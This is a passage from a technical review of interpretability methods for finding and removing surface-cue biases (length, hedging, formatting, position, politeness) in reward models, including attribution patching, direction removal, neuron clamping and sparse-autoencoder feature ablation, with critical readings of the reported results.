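The shortcut assumes that the reward keeps changing at its initial rate between the two activations. Suppose the reward contains a term a², and the swap changes a from 1 to 3. The true change is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at a = 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, half the real effect. The error is worse when a bonus levels off. If extra length stops raising the reward beyond 200 words, the gradient for a 300-word answer is zero, so the estimated effect of length is zero even though cutting the answer to 50 words would lower its reward.

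Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured these errors by comparing the estimates with true patching in language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks included recalling a fact and completing a sentence with the right name. Their main measure was the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, which was 7% to 69% of the range of true effects across 14 combinations of model and task. For Llama-3.1-8B, from the language model family on which the Skywork reward model is based, the error was about 20% on two tasks and 53% on factual recall.

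Errors of this size can hide an important component. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by true patching but 27th by the shortcut, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. A researcher who properly tested only the shortcut's top 20 would have missed it.

Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to how the network downstream of the patched component responds. The curvature of the component's own activation function barely predicted the error. They propose adding the next term of the Taylor expansion, ½ δᵀHδ, where H describes how the gradient changes. In the example with a², this adds ½ × 2 × 2² = 4 and brings the estimate to the correct 8. For Llama-3.1-8B on the name task, the correction cut the error from 20% to 8%, and splitting the change into five smaller steps cut it to 4%. On factual recall, five steps reduced it only from 53% to 49%.

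A large added term relative to the original estimate also warns that the estimate may be wrong. In one small model, Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 on this ratio caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

All of these tests changed a single token. Two complete answers may differ in hundreds of tokens, which makes δ larger, and the leading error grows with the square of δ. The shortcut is therefore likely to be less reliable on whole answers than it was in these tests, though Zhang and Wang did not test reward models. Researchers can reasonably use it to choose candidates, provided they then patch those candidates properly and don't treat a low estimate as evidence of no effect.

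### Patching on matched pairs

No published study appears to have patched a reward model on matched pairs of answers that differ in length, tone or agreement with the user. Nadaf's library includes small sets of such pairs, but he only scored them and did his patching on ordinary RewardBench pairs.

Related work doesn't fill this gap. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) proposes using patching to check which parts of a reward model handle rare kinds of text, but reports no experiment. *Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) patched hidden states between a base language model and its instruction-tuned version on 80 preference pairs, but it measured the probability of each answer under the language model and didn't involve a reward head.

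The closest evidence on sycophancy comes from language models that write answers. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compares questions with and without a user's stated opinion. In a Llama model, copying a late layer's activation from the run without the opinion into the run with it reduced sycophancy by 36%. Copying in the opposite direction raised it to 47%. A reward model built from the same kind of network might process the user's opinion similarly, but its training and output differ, so this remains a guess.

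The missing experiment looks feasible for agreement and tone, because researchers can choose wording that keeps the number of tokens equal. For example, the correct answer to a question might be 15, with the user suggesting 15 in one prompt and 12 in the other. The reward model might score "15" above "12" by 1.6 when the user suggests 15, but below it by 0.4 when the user suggests 12, a difference of 2.0. The researcher then scores both answers under the wrong suggestion again, replacing one block's output with its output from the run with the right suggestion. If "15" now leads by 1.1, patching that block has restored 1.5 of the 2.0 difference, a normalised effect of 0.75.

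To test tone, the two answers can differ in one word, as in "I am quite sure the answer is 15" and "I am not sure the answer is 15." Such pairs also keep the gradient shortcut close to the conditions in which Zhang and Wang tested it. They can't be used to test length, because alignment requires both answers to be the same length.

A convincing version of this experiment would need two comparisons missing from existing reward-model work. The first is a random control. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), which patches attention heads in language models that follow misleading hints, repeats its patches with three random sets of heads from the same layers. This shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing any heads at that depth. The second is to patch the same blocks between a right and a wrong answer with identical tone. A block that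 moves the reward a lot on the tone pairs but hardly at all on the correctness pairs would be a good candidate for a tone-specific component. If a block moved the reward on both, removing its contribution could also weaken the reward model's response to errors.

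## Removing a direction for length or uncertainty

Removing a direction is more targeted than activation patching, which replaces a block's entire output. It also needs only one hidden state per answer, so the two answers in a pair can have different lengths.

Fein and colleagues used this method for length, hedging, stated confidence and the position of an answer in a list. They tested five reward models. Three are second-generation Skywork models, one built on the language model Llama (8 billion parameters) and two on Qwen (8 billion and 0.6 billion). The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI, is also built on Llama. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a smaller kind of network.

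### Finding the direction

For length, the procedure works as follows.

1. Run the reward model on verbose and concise correct solutions to the same problems, and record the final hidden state of each.
2. Average the hidden states of the verbose solutions, average those of the concise ones, and subtract the second average from the first.
3. Scale the result to size 1. This is the direction p.
4. When scoring any new answer, measure how far its hidden state h extends along p, and subtract that component:

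h' = h − α(p·h)p

The strength α is 1 for full removal and 0.5 for half. Fein and colleagues used full removal in every experiment except one on stated confidence. The step is called null-space projection because full removal leaves the edited state with no component along p.

Removing several directions at once needs an extra step, because they may overlap. If the directions for length and hedging point partly the same way, subtracting both removes the shared part twice. Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation prevents this by subtracting from each new direction whatever it shares with the earlier ones.

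### Why this amounts to editing the reward head

In most reward models the final hidden state goes straight into the reward head, r = w·h + b. Substituting the edited state gives

r' = w·h − α(p·h)(w·p) + b = w'·h + b, where w' = w − α(w·p)p

So a developer can change the weights w once, instead of changing every answer's hidden state, and get identical rewards. In the earlier toy model, h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.3, 1.0), b = 0.2 and the reward is 2.0. If p = (0.6, 0.8, 0), then w·p is 0.72 and p·h is 0.4, so fully removing p from h lowers the reward by 0.72 × 0.4 = 0.288, to 1.712. Removing p from the weights instead changes them to (0.368, −0.276, 1.0), which also gives 1.712 with the original h.

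Removing p from the final hidden state leaves every earlier layer unchanged, so the experiment can test only how the head uses that state, not how the network computed it. If w·p is zero, removing p changes no reward, even if the hidden state clearly encodes the answer's length. If length affects the reward by changing how earlier layers assess the reasoning, the effect may reach the head along another direction, which this edit doesn't remove.

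Full removal also guarantees an average cue gap of zero on the pairs used to build p, whatever the cue was and however the reward model works. The average gap on those pairs is w·p multiplied by the size of the difference between the two averages, and full removal makes w'·p zero. A zero gap there is therefore not evidence about the reward model. The informative results are the size of the gap before the edit, the gap on new pairs, and the effect on the correctness gap.

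The correctness gap changes by −α(w·p)(p·Δ), where Δ is the difference between the hidden states of the right and wrong answers. The gap stays the same only if right and wrong answers don't differ along p, or if the head's weights have no component along p.

For DeBERTa, removing a direction is not equivalent to using a single new weight vector. Hugging Face's standard code, *modelling deberta v2*, passes the hidden state through an extra dense layer before the final weights, and its documentation lists GELU, a nonlinear function, as that layer's default activation. If the dense layer multiplies h by a matrix M, removing p from h has the same effect as replacing M with M − α(Mp)pᵀ. This still edits the head in a broad sense, but no new w can reproduce it, and the average cue gap need not fall to zero even on the construction pairs.

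### Length

The table gives the accuracy that Fein and colleagues measured on their GSM8K triplets before and after the edit. The gap is the accuracy for verbose correct solutions minus the accuracy for concise ones, in percentage points.

| Reward model | Concise correct: before → after (%) | Verbose correct: before → after (%) | Gap: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 | +34.2 → +0.8 |
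| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 | −11.8 → −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 | −13.9 → −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 | −25.0 → −6.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 | −7.5 → −5.5 |

DeBERTa's accuracy was at chance, but padding the correct solution raised it to 84%. Removing the length direction lowered it by 37 points, back to chance. This drop is a success because the lost accuracy came from the solution's length, not from an ability to check the arithmetic.

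The four newer models have the opposite problem. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the wrong solution higher in about 19% of cases when the correct one was concise and in 44% when it was verbose. The edit reduced the 44% to about 25% and barely changed accuracy when the correct solution was concise. This is good evidence that the head penalized solutions along the length direction, and did so enough to rank wrong solutions above correct ones.

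For Skywork-Llama-8B, the strongest of the five on RewardBench 2, most of the gap remained and the improvement on verbose solutions was not statistically significant, so a single length direction evidently explains little of this model's trouble with them. The edit should bring the average difference in reward close to zero on similar problems, but accuracy also depends on how much that difference varies across problems. If padding raises the scores of some correct solutions and lowers others by the same amount, the average difference is zero, but a model that usually ranks the correct solution first will lose more correct rankings than it gains. Unchecked mistakes in the rewrites may also contribute to the remaining gap.

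Fein and colleagues then applied the same directions, built only from grade-school maths, to RewardBench 2, a general benchmark covering safety, reasoning and chat. For DeBERTa, the rank correlation between an answer's length and its reward fell from 0.611 to 0.067. This is the clearest sign that the direction captured more than the style of padded maths answers.

For the newer models the correlation rose instead, from 0.369 to 0.441 for AllenAI-Llama-8B and by 0.009 to 0.038 for the three Skywork models. Removing a penalty should have this effect, but the correlations were already positive before the edit, even though these models penalised padding on maths problems. Longer answers on RewardBench 2 may be better on average, so a reward model can penalise padding and still give longer answers higher rewards. If the goal were a correlation of zero, the edit would seem to have failed on four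 of the five models. A correlation of zero can also be misleading. Lamparth and colleagues describe a published length correction that brought the correlation to zero on audit data, but the bias returned on three of four reward models once they were used to pick the best of many drafts.

### Hedging

Fein and colleagues built the hedging direction from their fixed templates, using four question sets covering general knowledge, school maths, academic subjects and mixed reasoning tasks.

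Before the edit, adding the hedge to the correct answer made the reward models prefer a direct wrong answer more often, which lowered their accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drops ranged from 9.4 points (DeBERTa) to 30.6 (Skywork-Qwen-0.6B). After the edit, adding the hedge changed accuracy by between -1.8 and +3.6 points. On the maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B ranked the hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one 26.5% of the time before the edit and 68.1% after it.

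The original preference against hedging held even when both answers were wrong. On maths, the same model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer in only 0.7% of cases, and the edit raised this to 60.2%. AllenAI-Llama-8B was an exception on the general-knowledge questions, where it preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time before the edit.

These large effects show that the heads depended on whatever separates the two templates. Since every pair used the same stock phrase, that could be doubt in general or just those words. A test on RewardBench 2 gives some support to the idea that it was doubt in general. Fein and colleagues collected 257 cases where removing the hedging direction changed which answer a reward model preferred, and had GPT-5.1 rate each answer's uncertainty from 1 to 10. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29 and the old ones 2.40, a small but statistically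 clear difference.

They also report that the edited reward models usually preferred the direct version of the correct answer to the hedged one if they had picked that answer from among the direct versions. If they had picked a wrong answer, they usually preferred the hedged version of the correct one. Averaged over the four datasets, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version 65% of the time when it had picked correctly and 39% when it had not. Before the edit, the figures were 98% and 94%.

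This looks like a reward model that penalises doubt only when it can identify the correct answer. I would not rely on that interpretation, and neither should a developer, because the way the questions are sorted could produce much of the pattern. A question goes in the "right" group when the direct version of the correct answer gets a high reward. Any quirk that raises the reward for that exact wording makes the question more likely to land in that group and the direct version more likely to beat the hedged one. DeBERTa, which was at chance on the maths solutions, also shows the pattern, at 59% and 40%. Its 19-point difference is about the same as that of Skywork-Qwen-8B (68% and 48%), a far better model. AllenAI-Llama-8B has a 38-point difference, so sorting may not explain everything. Sorting the questions by the reward for a paraphrase of each answer would separate the two explanations.

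### Stated confidence, and removing too much

In a related experiment, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to the correct answer and recorded which version got the highest reward. A well-calibrated reward model should give the highest reward to "high" on questions it gets right and to "low" on questions it gets wrong. They measured calibration with a rank correlation between the preferred label and whether the model had identified the correct answer. They then removed a direction for each label at three strengths.

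| Reward model | Before | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | −0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B and made it the best-calibrated model of the five. It eliminated most of the calibration in the two Llama-based models, and the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B fell from 0.350 to 0.129.

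The formula for w' helps explain this. The label directions can carry both a blanket preference for "high" and a more useful signal that links the label to how good the answer seems, and full removal deletes both. This may improve a model with a strong blanket preference and little useful signal, but a model that was already using the labels sensibly loses more than it gains. At α = 1.5, the head responds to those directions at half the original strength with the opposite sign, and the correlation almost vanishes in all four newer models.

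The best strength differs between models. Developers can't work it out from how the directions are constructed, so they have to measure calibration on questions with known answers and choose. The best gain for Skywork-Llama-8B is 0.003, well inside the reported uncertainty of 0.009, although Fein and colleagues say that varying α gives a significant increase for every model.

### Position, and damage to general accuracy

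Reward models can also favour an answer because of where it appears in a list of options. DeBERTa favoured the last option and the newer models favoured the first. On multiple-choice maths, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions A to D was 27.7 points, and removing the position directions cut it to 4.3. The same intervention left Skywork-Llama-8B's standard deviation near 7.6 points.

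In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, a linear classifier could read the answer's position from the final hidden state with a score of 0.889, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing one direction lowered the score to 0.511, but removing the position directions only reduced the bias from 17.2 points to 16.0. One explanation is that position affects how earlier layers evaluate the options. The final hidden state would then already represent the correct answer as worse in some positions, and removing the position information wouldn't undo that. A null result from this method therefore cannot show that the reward is independent of a cue.

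To check for general damage, Fein and colleagues compared accuracy on RewardBench 2 before and after each edit. Average accuracy across the five models was 70.1% before the length edit and 69.3% after it. Every edit passed a non-inferiority test, meaning the data ruled out an accuracy loss larger than 5 percentage points. They chose this margin because it is roughly the spread among the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

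A five-point margin is generous if the top five models are within five points of each other. Individual models also differed from the average. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9 points of accuracy from the length edit, while DeBERTa's accuracy started at 26.4% and had little room to fall. AllenAI-Llama-8B's average lead of preferred over rejected answers also fell, from 2.81 to 2.49. Fein and colleagues interpret such narrowing as the removal of rewards for surface features. But because this model's accuracy fell too, its length direction probably also carried some information about quality. Removing the hedging direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B cut its average lead by 28%, from 10.68 to 7.64, but accuracy rose slightly, from 85.4% to 86.0%, so that narrowing looks more like a change in the scale of the scores.

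### BiasReducer

*BiasReducer*, which Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, also edits only the reward head. It learns the directions from far more data and selects which cues to correct for each new dataset.

The method starts from the small encoder described earlier, which has one coordinate per attribute and was trained on 53,678 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training pushes the length coordinate to track natural differences in word count more closely than any other coordinate does, and the rewrites determine its sign.

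The coordinate detects the attribute but doesn't say how to edit the head. For that, Liu and colleagues run the encoder on individual answers and compute the covariance C between the hidden state and the coordinate, which points in the direction the hidden state tends to move as the coordinate rises. The edit is

w' = w − λ(w·C / C·C)C

The formula is the same as before, with C scaled to size 1 in place of p and λ in place of α. If the coordinate were a label, 1 for verbose and 0 for concise, C would point along the difference of means. At λ = 1, the edited reward has no linear correlation with the coordinate on the data used to compute C.

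The choice of C matters a great deal. Editing along the encoder's reconstruction vector for the same attribute improved accuracy by only about half a point on each of three benchmarks, while editing along the covariance direction improved it by 6 to 16 points. The covariance direction includes everything that varies with the attribute in ordinary answers. For length, this could include thoroughness, which may partly explain the much larger effect.

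Liu and colleagues choose the strength λ from twelve values between 0.125 and 2. They pick the value that changes rewards the most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by more than 2 points. They do not choose λ to bring the cue gap to zero.

The method chooses edits for a new dataset without using data on which answers people preferred. It ranks the attributes by how strongly the original reward varies with each one, ranks them again by how much each edit would change the rewards, and adds the two ranks. It then applies either the top edit alone or a combination of up to four. In 35 tests on subsets of one benchmark, the combination included the most helpful edit 30 times. Choosing four of the seven edits at random would have included it about 20 times.

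The results below are average accuracies over five reward models. The benchmarks are RM-Bench-Hard, where the better answer has the plainer style; Arena-StyleConflict, where people preferred the shorter answer; and JudgeBiasBench, which covers seven superficial qualities such as assertiveness and sentiment. The fine-tuning baseline trains the reward model further on preference pairs built to weaken its biases.

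| Benchmark | Original (%) | Fine-tuning baseline (%) | One edit (%) | Up to four edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

The combined edit gains 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points, an impressive engineering result for a change to one weight vector. It beats the fine-tuning baseline on all three averages.

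### Accuracy gains and cue gaps

The accuracy gains are weaker evidence that the original reward depended on a particular cue. On Arena-StyleConflict, a rule that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%, so adding a length penalty will tend to raise accuracy there whether or not the reward model favoured longer answers.

Suppose a reward model's cue gap for length is already zero, and someone subtracts 0.01 from the reward for each word. On the maths solutions, where the verbose version is about 306 words longer, the cue gap will go from 0 to about −3, which is a new bias against longer answers. Accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict will very likely rise anyway, so the change would look like an improvement on that benchmark.

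Something like this seems to have happened with Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the five models. The method chose the length edit for Arena-StyleConflict. Accuracy rose by 4.0 points at λ = 1, which removes the linear correlation, and by 16.35 points at the strength the validation rule selected. In the combined edit for the same benchmark, λ for length is 1.5, which halves the original dependence on that direction and reverses its sign. Most of the gain from the length edit therefore came from raising λ above 1.

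An accuracy gain doesn't confirm that the edit acted on the named attribute. Liu and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary sparse autoencoder, assigning each attribute to the coordinate that matched it best. The average correlation between coordinate and attribute was only 0.26, compared with 0.55 for their own encoder, but the combined edit still raised accuracy by 5.0 points on RM-Bench-Hard and 7.4 on Arena-StyleConflict. On GRM-8B, a reward model based on Llama, the sycophancy edit alone raised accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict by 11.5 points, more than the 8.4 from the edit the method selected. That benchmark selects for length and formatting and doesn't specifically test agreement. The "sycophancy" direction may overlap with length, or the edit may help for some other reason, and the accuracy gain doesn't show which.

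A cue gap that closes on matched pairs is more specific, because the answers differ mainly in the cue and a gap of zero has a clear meaning. The pairs must be new, since full removal automatically closes the average gap on the pairs used to build the direction. A strong test would build the length direction from maths solutions, then measure both gaps on padded and concise answers to questions from another subject, such as history.

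## Clamping neurons and switching off sparse-autoencoder features

Removing a direction from the final hidden state doesn't change any earlier layer. Researchers have intervened earlier in the network by holding individual neurons at fixed values or switching off features from sparse autoencoders. Both approaches assume that a small part of the network represents the surface cue and little else.

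### Choosing neurons by rank correlation

Shinoda and colleagues tested their neuron method, CIRM (Causal Intervention for Reward Models), on two open reward models. GRM has 2 billion parameters and is based on Gemma, while FsfairX has about 7 billion and is based on Llama 3. A neuron here is a single number that an attention block or MLP computes, and FsfairX has 2.2 million of them.

1. Take 500 examples from RewardBench and measure five cues in each answer: the number of characters, the number of paragraph breaks, the share of its words that also occur in the prompt, the number of exclamation marks, and the number of double asterisks, which mark bold text.
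2. Record every neuron's activity at the last token.
3. For each cue, compute the Spearman rank correlation between the cue and each neuron. This compares two orderings of the answers, one by the cue and one by the neuron's activity. A neuron whose activity always rises with length gets a correlation of 1, even if it doesn't rise in proportion.
4. Keep the k neurons with the highest correlations and the k with the lowest.
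5. When scoring a new answer, replace each chosen neuron's activity with its median over the 500 examples.

Shinoda and colleagues allowed seven values of k for each cue, from 50 to 5,000, which makes 16,807 combinations for five cues. They used a search algorithm to try 100 of these and chose between them using the same 500 examples. The selected combinations covered 21,500 neurons in GRM (1.7% of the total) and 1,900 in FsfairX (0.085%).

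The correlations come from ordinary answers rather than matched pairs, so a neuron that responds to the number of reasoning steps would also correlate with length. A neuron can also follow length closely without affecting the reward, and clamping tests only whether it affects the reward.

### Changes of one or two pairs

The table shows accuracy before and after the clamp, in per cent.

| Test | FsfairX | GRM |
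|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, better answer longer | 95.14 → 95.25 | 89.94 → 90.17 |
| RewardBench, better answer shorter | 77.93 → 78.02 | 89.34 → 89.42 |
| RM-Bench Easy | 88.43 → 88.95 | 86.68 → 86.18 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 75.74 → 75.74 | 71.47 → 71.87 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 49.82 → 49.04 | 45.68 → 47.59 |

Most of these changes are tiny. When the better answer was shorter, FsfairX's accuracy figures fit 943 and 944 correct rankings out of 1,210, a net change of one pair. When the better answer had fewer exclamation marks, its accuracy rose from 71.13% to 72.16%, which also fits a net change of one pair, from 69 to 70 correct out of 97.

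Shinoda and colleagues conclude that CIRM makes reward models less sensitive to surface cues without the usual trade-offs, in which accuracy improves on one kind of pair and falls on another. But an intervention that hardly changes any rankings would also avoid those trade-offs.

GRM's results on RM-Bench are better evidence. Its accuracy rose by 1.9 points on Hard, fell by 0.5 on Easy and rose slightly on Normal, which is roughly what we would expect if some of the clamped neurons had been adding a bonus for style. FsfairX's accuracy moved in the opposite direction on both Hard and Easy. FsfairX also seemed to have more bias to correct, since its accuracy was 17 points lower when the better answer was shorter, while GRM's was about the same either way. But the search chose 11 times as many neurons in GRM, which Shinoda and colleagues suggest may explain why FsfairX didn't improve.

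Cruder corrections had much larger effects. Subtracting 0.001 from the reward for every character raised FsfairX's accuracy to 85.12% when the better answer was shorter and to 59.55% on RM-Bench Hard, but lowered it by 6 points on Easy. Estimating the effect of length with a regression and subtracting it raised accuracy on Hard to 80.07% but lowered it on Easy to 59.64%. This overcorrected, because the reward model then did better when the worse answer had the richer style.

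There are several ways to read FsfairX's near-zero result:

- The clamped neurons may follow the cues without having much effect on the reward.
- They may affect it, but other neurons carry the same information. More than 99.9% of FsfairX's neurons stayed free, and if the clamp applies only at the last token, that token can still pick up information about length from the others in later layers.
- The rewards may have changed without changing many rankings.
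- The search may have favoured a light touch, since it looked for high benchmark accuracy and not for low dependence on the cues.

An example from Shinoda and colleagues shows how much the rankings can depend on near-ties. FsfairX gave −3.0312 to a well-formatted answer about autumn leaves that included a made-up "autumn hormone", and −3.0468 to a plain, correct one. After the clamp, the rewards were −3.1250 and −3.0625. The clamp shifted the gap by about 0.08 in favour of the correct answer, which reversed the order only because the two rewards had been almost equal. Measuring the cue gap on matched pairs would show whether shifts of this size are typical. Until someone does that, the FsfairX result is not evidence that the model's reward is independent of length.

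Shinoda and colleagues also located the neurons with the 500 highest and 500 lowest correlations for each cue. In both models these neurons were mostly in early layers. The exception was word overlap in FsfairX, which they link to summarisation data in its training. The neurons for length were mainly in the query projections, the part of an attention block that determines which other tokens a token takes information from. Because Shinoda and colleagues didn't clamp early and late layers separately, these correlations don't show where in the model the reward comes to depend on each cue.

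### Rewriting a hidden state as features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so clamping it can disturb all of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting the hidden state h as a sum:

h = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + e

Each d is a fixed vector for one feature, and each z is that feature's activity on the current text. The vector c is a constant, and e is the reconstruction error, the part of h that the autoencoder does not reproduce. Training keeps e small while allowing only a few features to be active at once. The autoencoders Sun and colleagues used have 131,072 features for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, and only about 34 to 50 are active at a time in the early layers.

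Applied to the final hidden state, the sum also splits up the reward:

r = w·h + b = (w·c + b) + z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + … + w·e

The product w·d is the feature's reward alignment, the amount of reward the feature adds per unit of activity. With the earlier toy head, w = (0.8, 0.3, 1.0), a feature with d = (0.6, 0.8, 0) has an alignment of 0.72. If its activity is 0.5, switching it off lowers the reward by 0.36. Switching off a feature changes nothing in answers where it is inactive, whereas removing a direction changes every hidden state that has a component along it.

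Reward alignment has this simple meaning only at the final hidden state. A feature in layer 3 affects the reward through about 28 later layers, so the researcher has to either measure its effect by switching it off and running the rest of the network, or estimate the effect from a gradient.

The autoencoder's features don't come with labels either, which is why Liu and colleagues tied coordinates to attributes during training. Usually a person or a language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a description, which can be wrong. For example, one layer-3 feature that Sun and colleagues selected has an automatic label about data structures and programming functions, but the example texts show that it responds to the asterisks and underscores that mark emphasis.

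### An early study of a preference model

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues had already used sparse autoencoders to study the rewards learned by language models of 70 and 410 million parameters, in *Early experiments in reward model interpretation*. In a 2024 forum post, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann studied a larger reward model, with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on the HH-RLHF dataset. They trained autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on six of its layers.

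They took the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward differences and used the gradient shortcut to pick 300 candidate features. They then ran the model with each feature switched off in turn.

Switching off a feature that was active on the word "know" after "I don't" raised the reward for one answer from 4.79 to 6.02. On the model's own training examples, preferred answers scored only 1.36 higher than rejected ones on average, so one stock phrase could cancel most of a typical preference. Other features lowered the reward for web addresses. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward. So did a reply telling the user that they were right and the assistant was wrong, and results were similar on three other factual questions. Switching off three features for "I stand corrected" and "You're right" lowered the reward for that reply, but not by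 enough to explain the whole increase.

Features repeatedly had clear effects, yet after a couple of hours of trying, Riggs and Brinkmann couldn't account for all of the reward differences. One reason is that the autoencoder can split a single cue across several features. For example, repeated text activated one feature on the repeated words and another on the punctuation after them. The answers they wrote themselves also differed in details such as final full stops, which affected the reward too.

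One reader of the post asked whether simply reading and editing high-scoring answers would reveal the same biases. The author replied that features also show when an edit has accidentally changed something else that affects the reward. Another reader suggested that the invented answers might be too unlike the training data. The author agreed that this was probably true of the thank-you examples, so their large bonus may reflect how the model reacts to strange text more than how it ordinarily scores answers. The reward model was also weak by later standards.

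### SteerRM

SteerRM applies the idea to newer reward models and starts from matched pairs. Sun and colleagues used autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the base language model Llama-3.1-8B, so they didn't have to train anything.

1. Run the reward model on the 500 pairs of answers that differ only in Markdown. In layers 0 to 9, encode each token's hidden state into features, and average each feature's activity over the answer and prompt, leaving out special tokens.
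2. For each feature and each pair, subtract the plain version's average from the Markdown version's.
3. Compute the mean and variance of this difference over the 500 pairs. Scale each to run from 0 to 1 across all features and layers, and combine them as score = mean / (variance + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
4. Keep the ten features with the highest scores, counting only those that are more active on Markdown.
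5. When scoring a new answer, encode the hidden state at each selected layer, set the chosen features to zero, decode the result, and pass it on in place of the original hidden state.

In an invented example, one feature has a scaled mean of 0.8 and a scaled variance of 0.4, which gives a score of about 2. Another has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.1, which gives a score of about 5. The method ranks the weaker feature higher because it responds more consistently.

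The feature score doesn't use the reward. A feature can respond strongly to Markdown without affecting the reward, so a change in the scores after step 5 is informative. The chosen features look plausible. One in layer 3 is active on bold markers, and one in layer 0 responds to any double asterisks.

Most of the 100 highest-scoring features were in the first few layers, which supports the idea that the network detects markup early. But the search stopped at layer 9 because the autoencoders reproduced the reward model's later hidden states badly, so later layers may also have features for formatting.

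The table shows each reward model's percentage accuracy on RM-Bench when unedited, with its own ten features switched off, and with the ten features found on Skywork switched off instead. Base-RM, Instruct-RM and Tulu are reward models from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 | 70.3 → 71.5 |
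| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 → 75.9 | 73.4 → 71.2 → 70.0 | 47.5 → 54.9 → 56.1 | 69.5 → 69.1 → 67.3 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 → 72.7 | 73.7 → 73.0 → 72.6 | 53.7 → 61.0 → 67.9 | 70.5 → 70.8 → 71.1 |
| Base-RM | 85.5 → 81.3 → 72.4 | 73.3 → 71.8 → 70.1 | 51.0 → 54.4 → 52.3 | 69.9 → 69.2 → 64.9 |
| Instruct-RM | 90.7 → 87.1 → 75.9 | 75.8 → 75.1 → 75.7 | 43.8 → 50.1 → 52.0 | 70.1 → 70.8 → 67.9 |
| Tulu | 91.9 → 86.4 → 54.2 | 73.8 → 73.6 → 63.4 | 33.9 → 44.2 → 62.3 | 66.5 → 68.1 → 60.0 |

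When their own features were switched off, the reward models gained an average of 7.3 points on Hard and lost 5.1 on Easy. They lost 1.0 on Normal, where both answers have the same formatting. This is close to what should happen if the edit removes part of a formatting bonus and barely changes how the models respond to correctness. It is much stronger evidence than the neuron results, though the six models are not six independent tests, since QRM and URM both started from Skywork models. All six models also lost points on Normal, so the edit probably does slight damage.

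The edit cut the average difference between Easy and Hard from 41.9 points to 29.5. About 70% of the difference remained, which doesn't show that the edit lets reward models judge answers solely on their content, as Sun and colleagues write. Some of the remaining difference may come from length. Correcting for length alone reversed FsfairX's results on Easy and Hard, so the styles in RM-Bench must differ in length as well as markup.

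They want to reduce the cue gap, which they define on their matched pairs, but they judge the method by accuracy on RM-Bench. Reporting the gap on new matched pairs would have shown how much of the Markdown bonus comes from the ten features.

### Gemma, politeness and Tulu

The effect also appeared outside Llama, when Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on a 2-billion-parameter reward model based on Gemma, with autoencoders made for that family. The score on Hard rose from 39.1% to 44.8%, Easy fell from 87.6% to 83.3%, and Normal barely changed (68.2% to 68.1%).

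They also tested politeness by adding phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 plain-text pairs from the maths and code parts of RM-Bench. Skywork's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%. They then found ten politeness features in the same way and switched them off, and accuracy on the altered pairs rose to 66.0%. These percentages correspond to 131, 122 and 132 correct rankings. The results table doesn't give the edited model's accuracy on the original pairs. If that rose too, part of the recovery was unrelated to politeness.

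When transferred to the five other reward models, Skywork's ten features raised accuracy on Hard in all of them. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the models represent formatting in a shared way, but the average fell in four of the five.

In the clearest case, Tulu, the average fell from 66.5% to 60.0% and Normal fell by 10.4 points, which the loss of a simple formatting bonus can't explain. Easy also ended up below Hard, at 54.2% and 62.3%, so the model now did better when the worse answer had more formatting. Removing a bonus should bring the two scores closer together without reversing their order.

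Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu uses the same features to judge clarity or structure. They may be right, but the result also shows that the method is sensitive to the choice of features. Tulu's own ten features came from the same autoencoders and the same 500 answer pairs, and switching those off raised its average to 68.1%.

### The reconstructed model as the baseline

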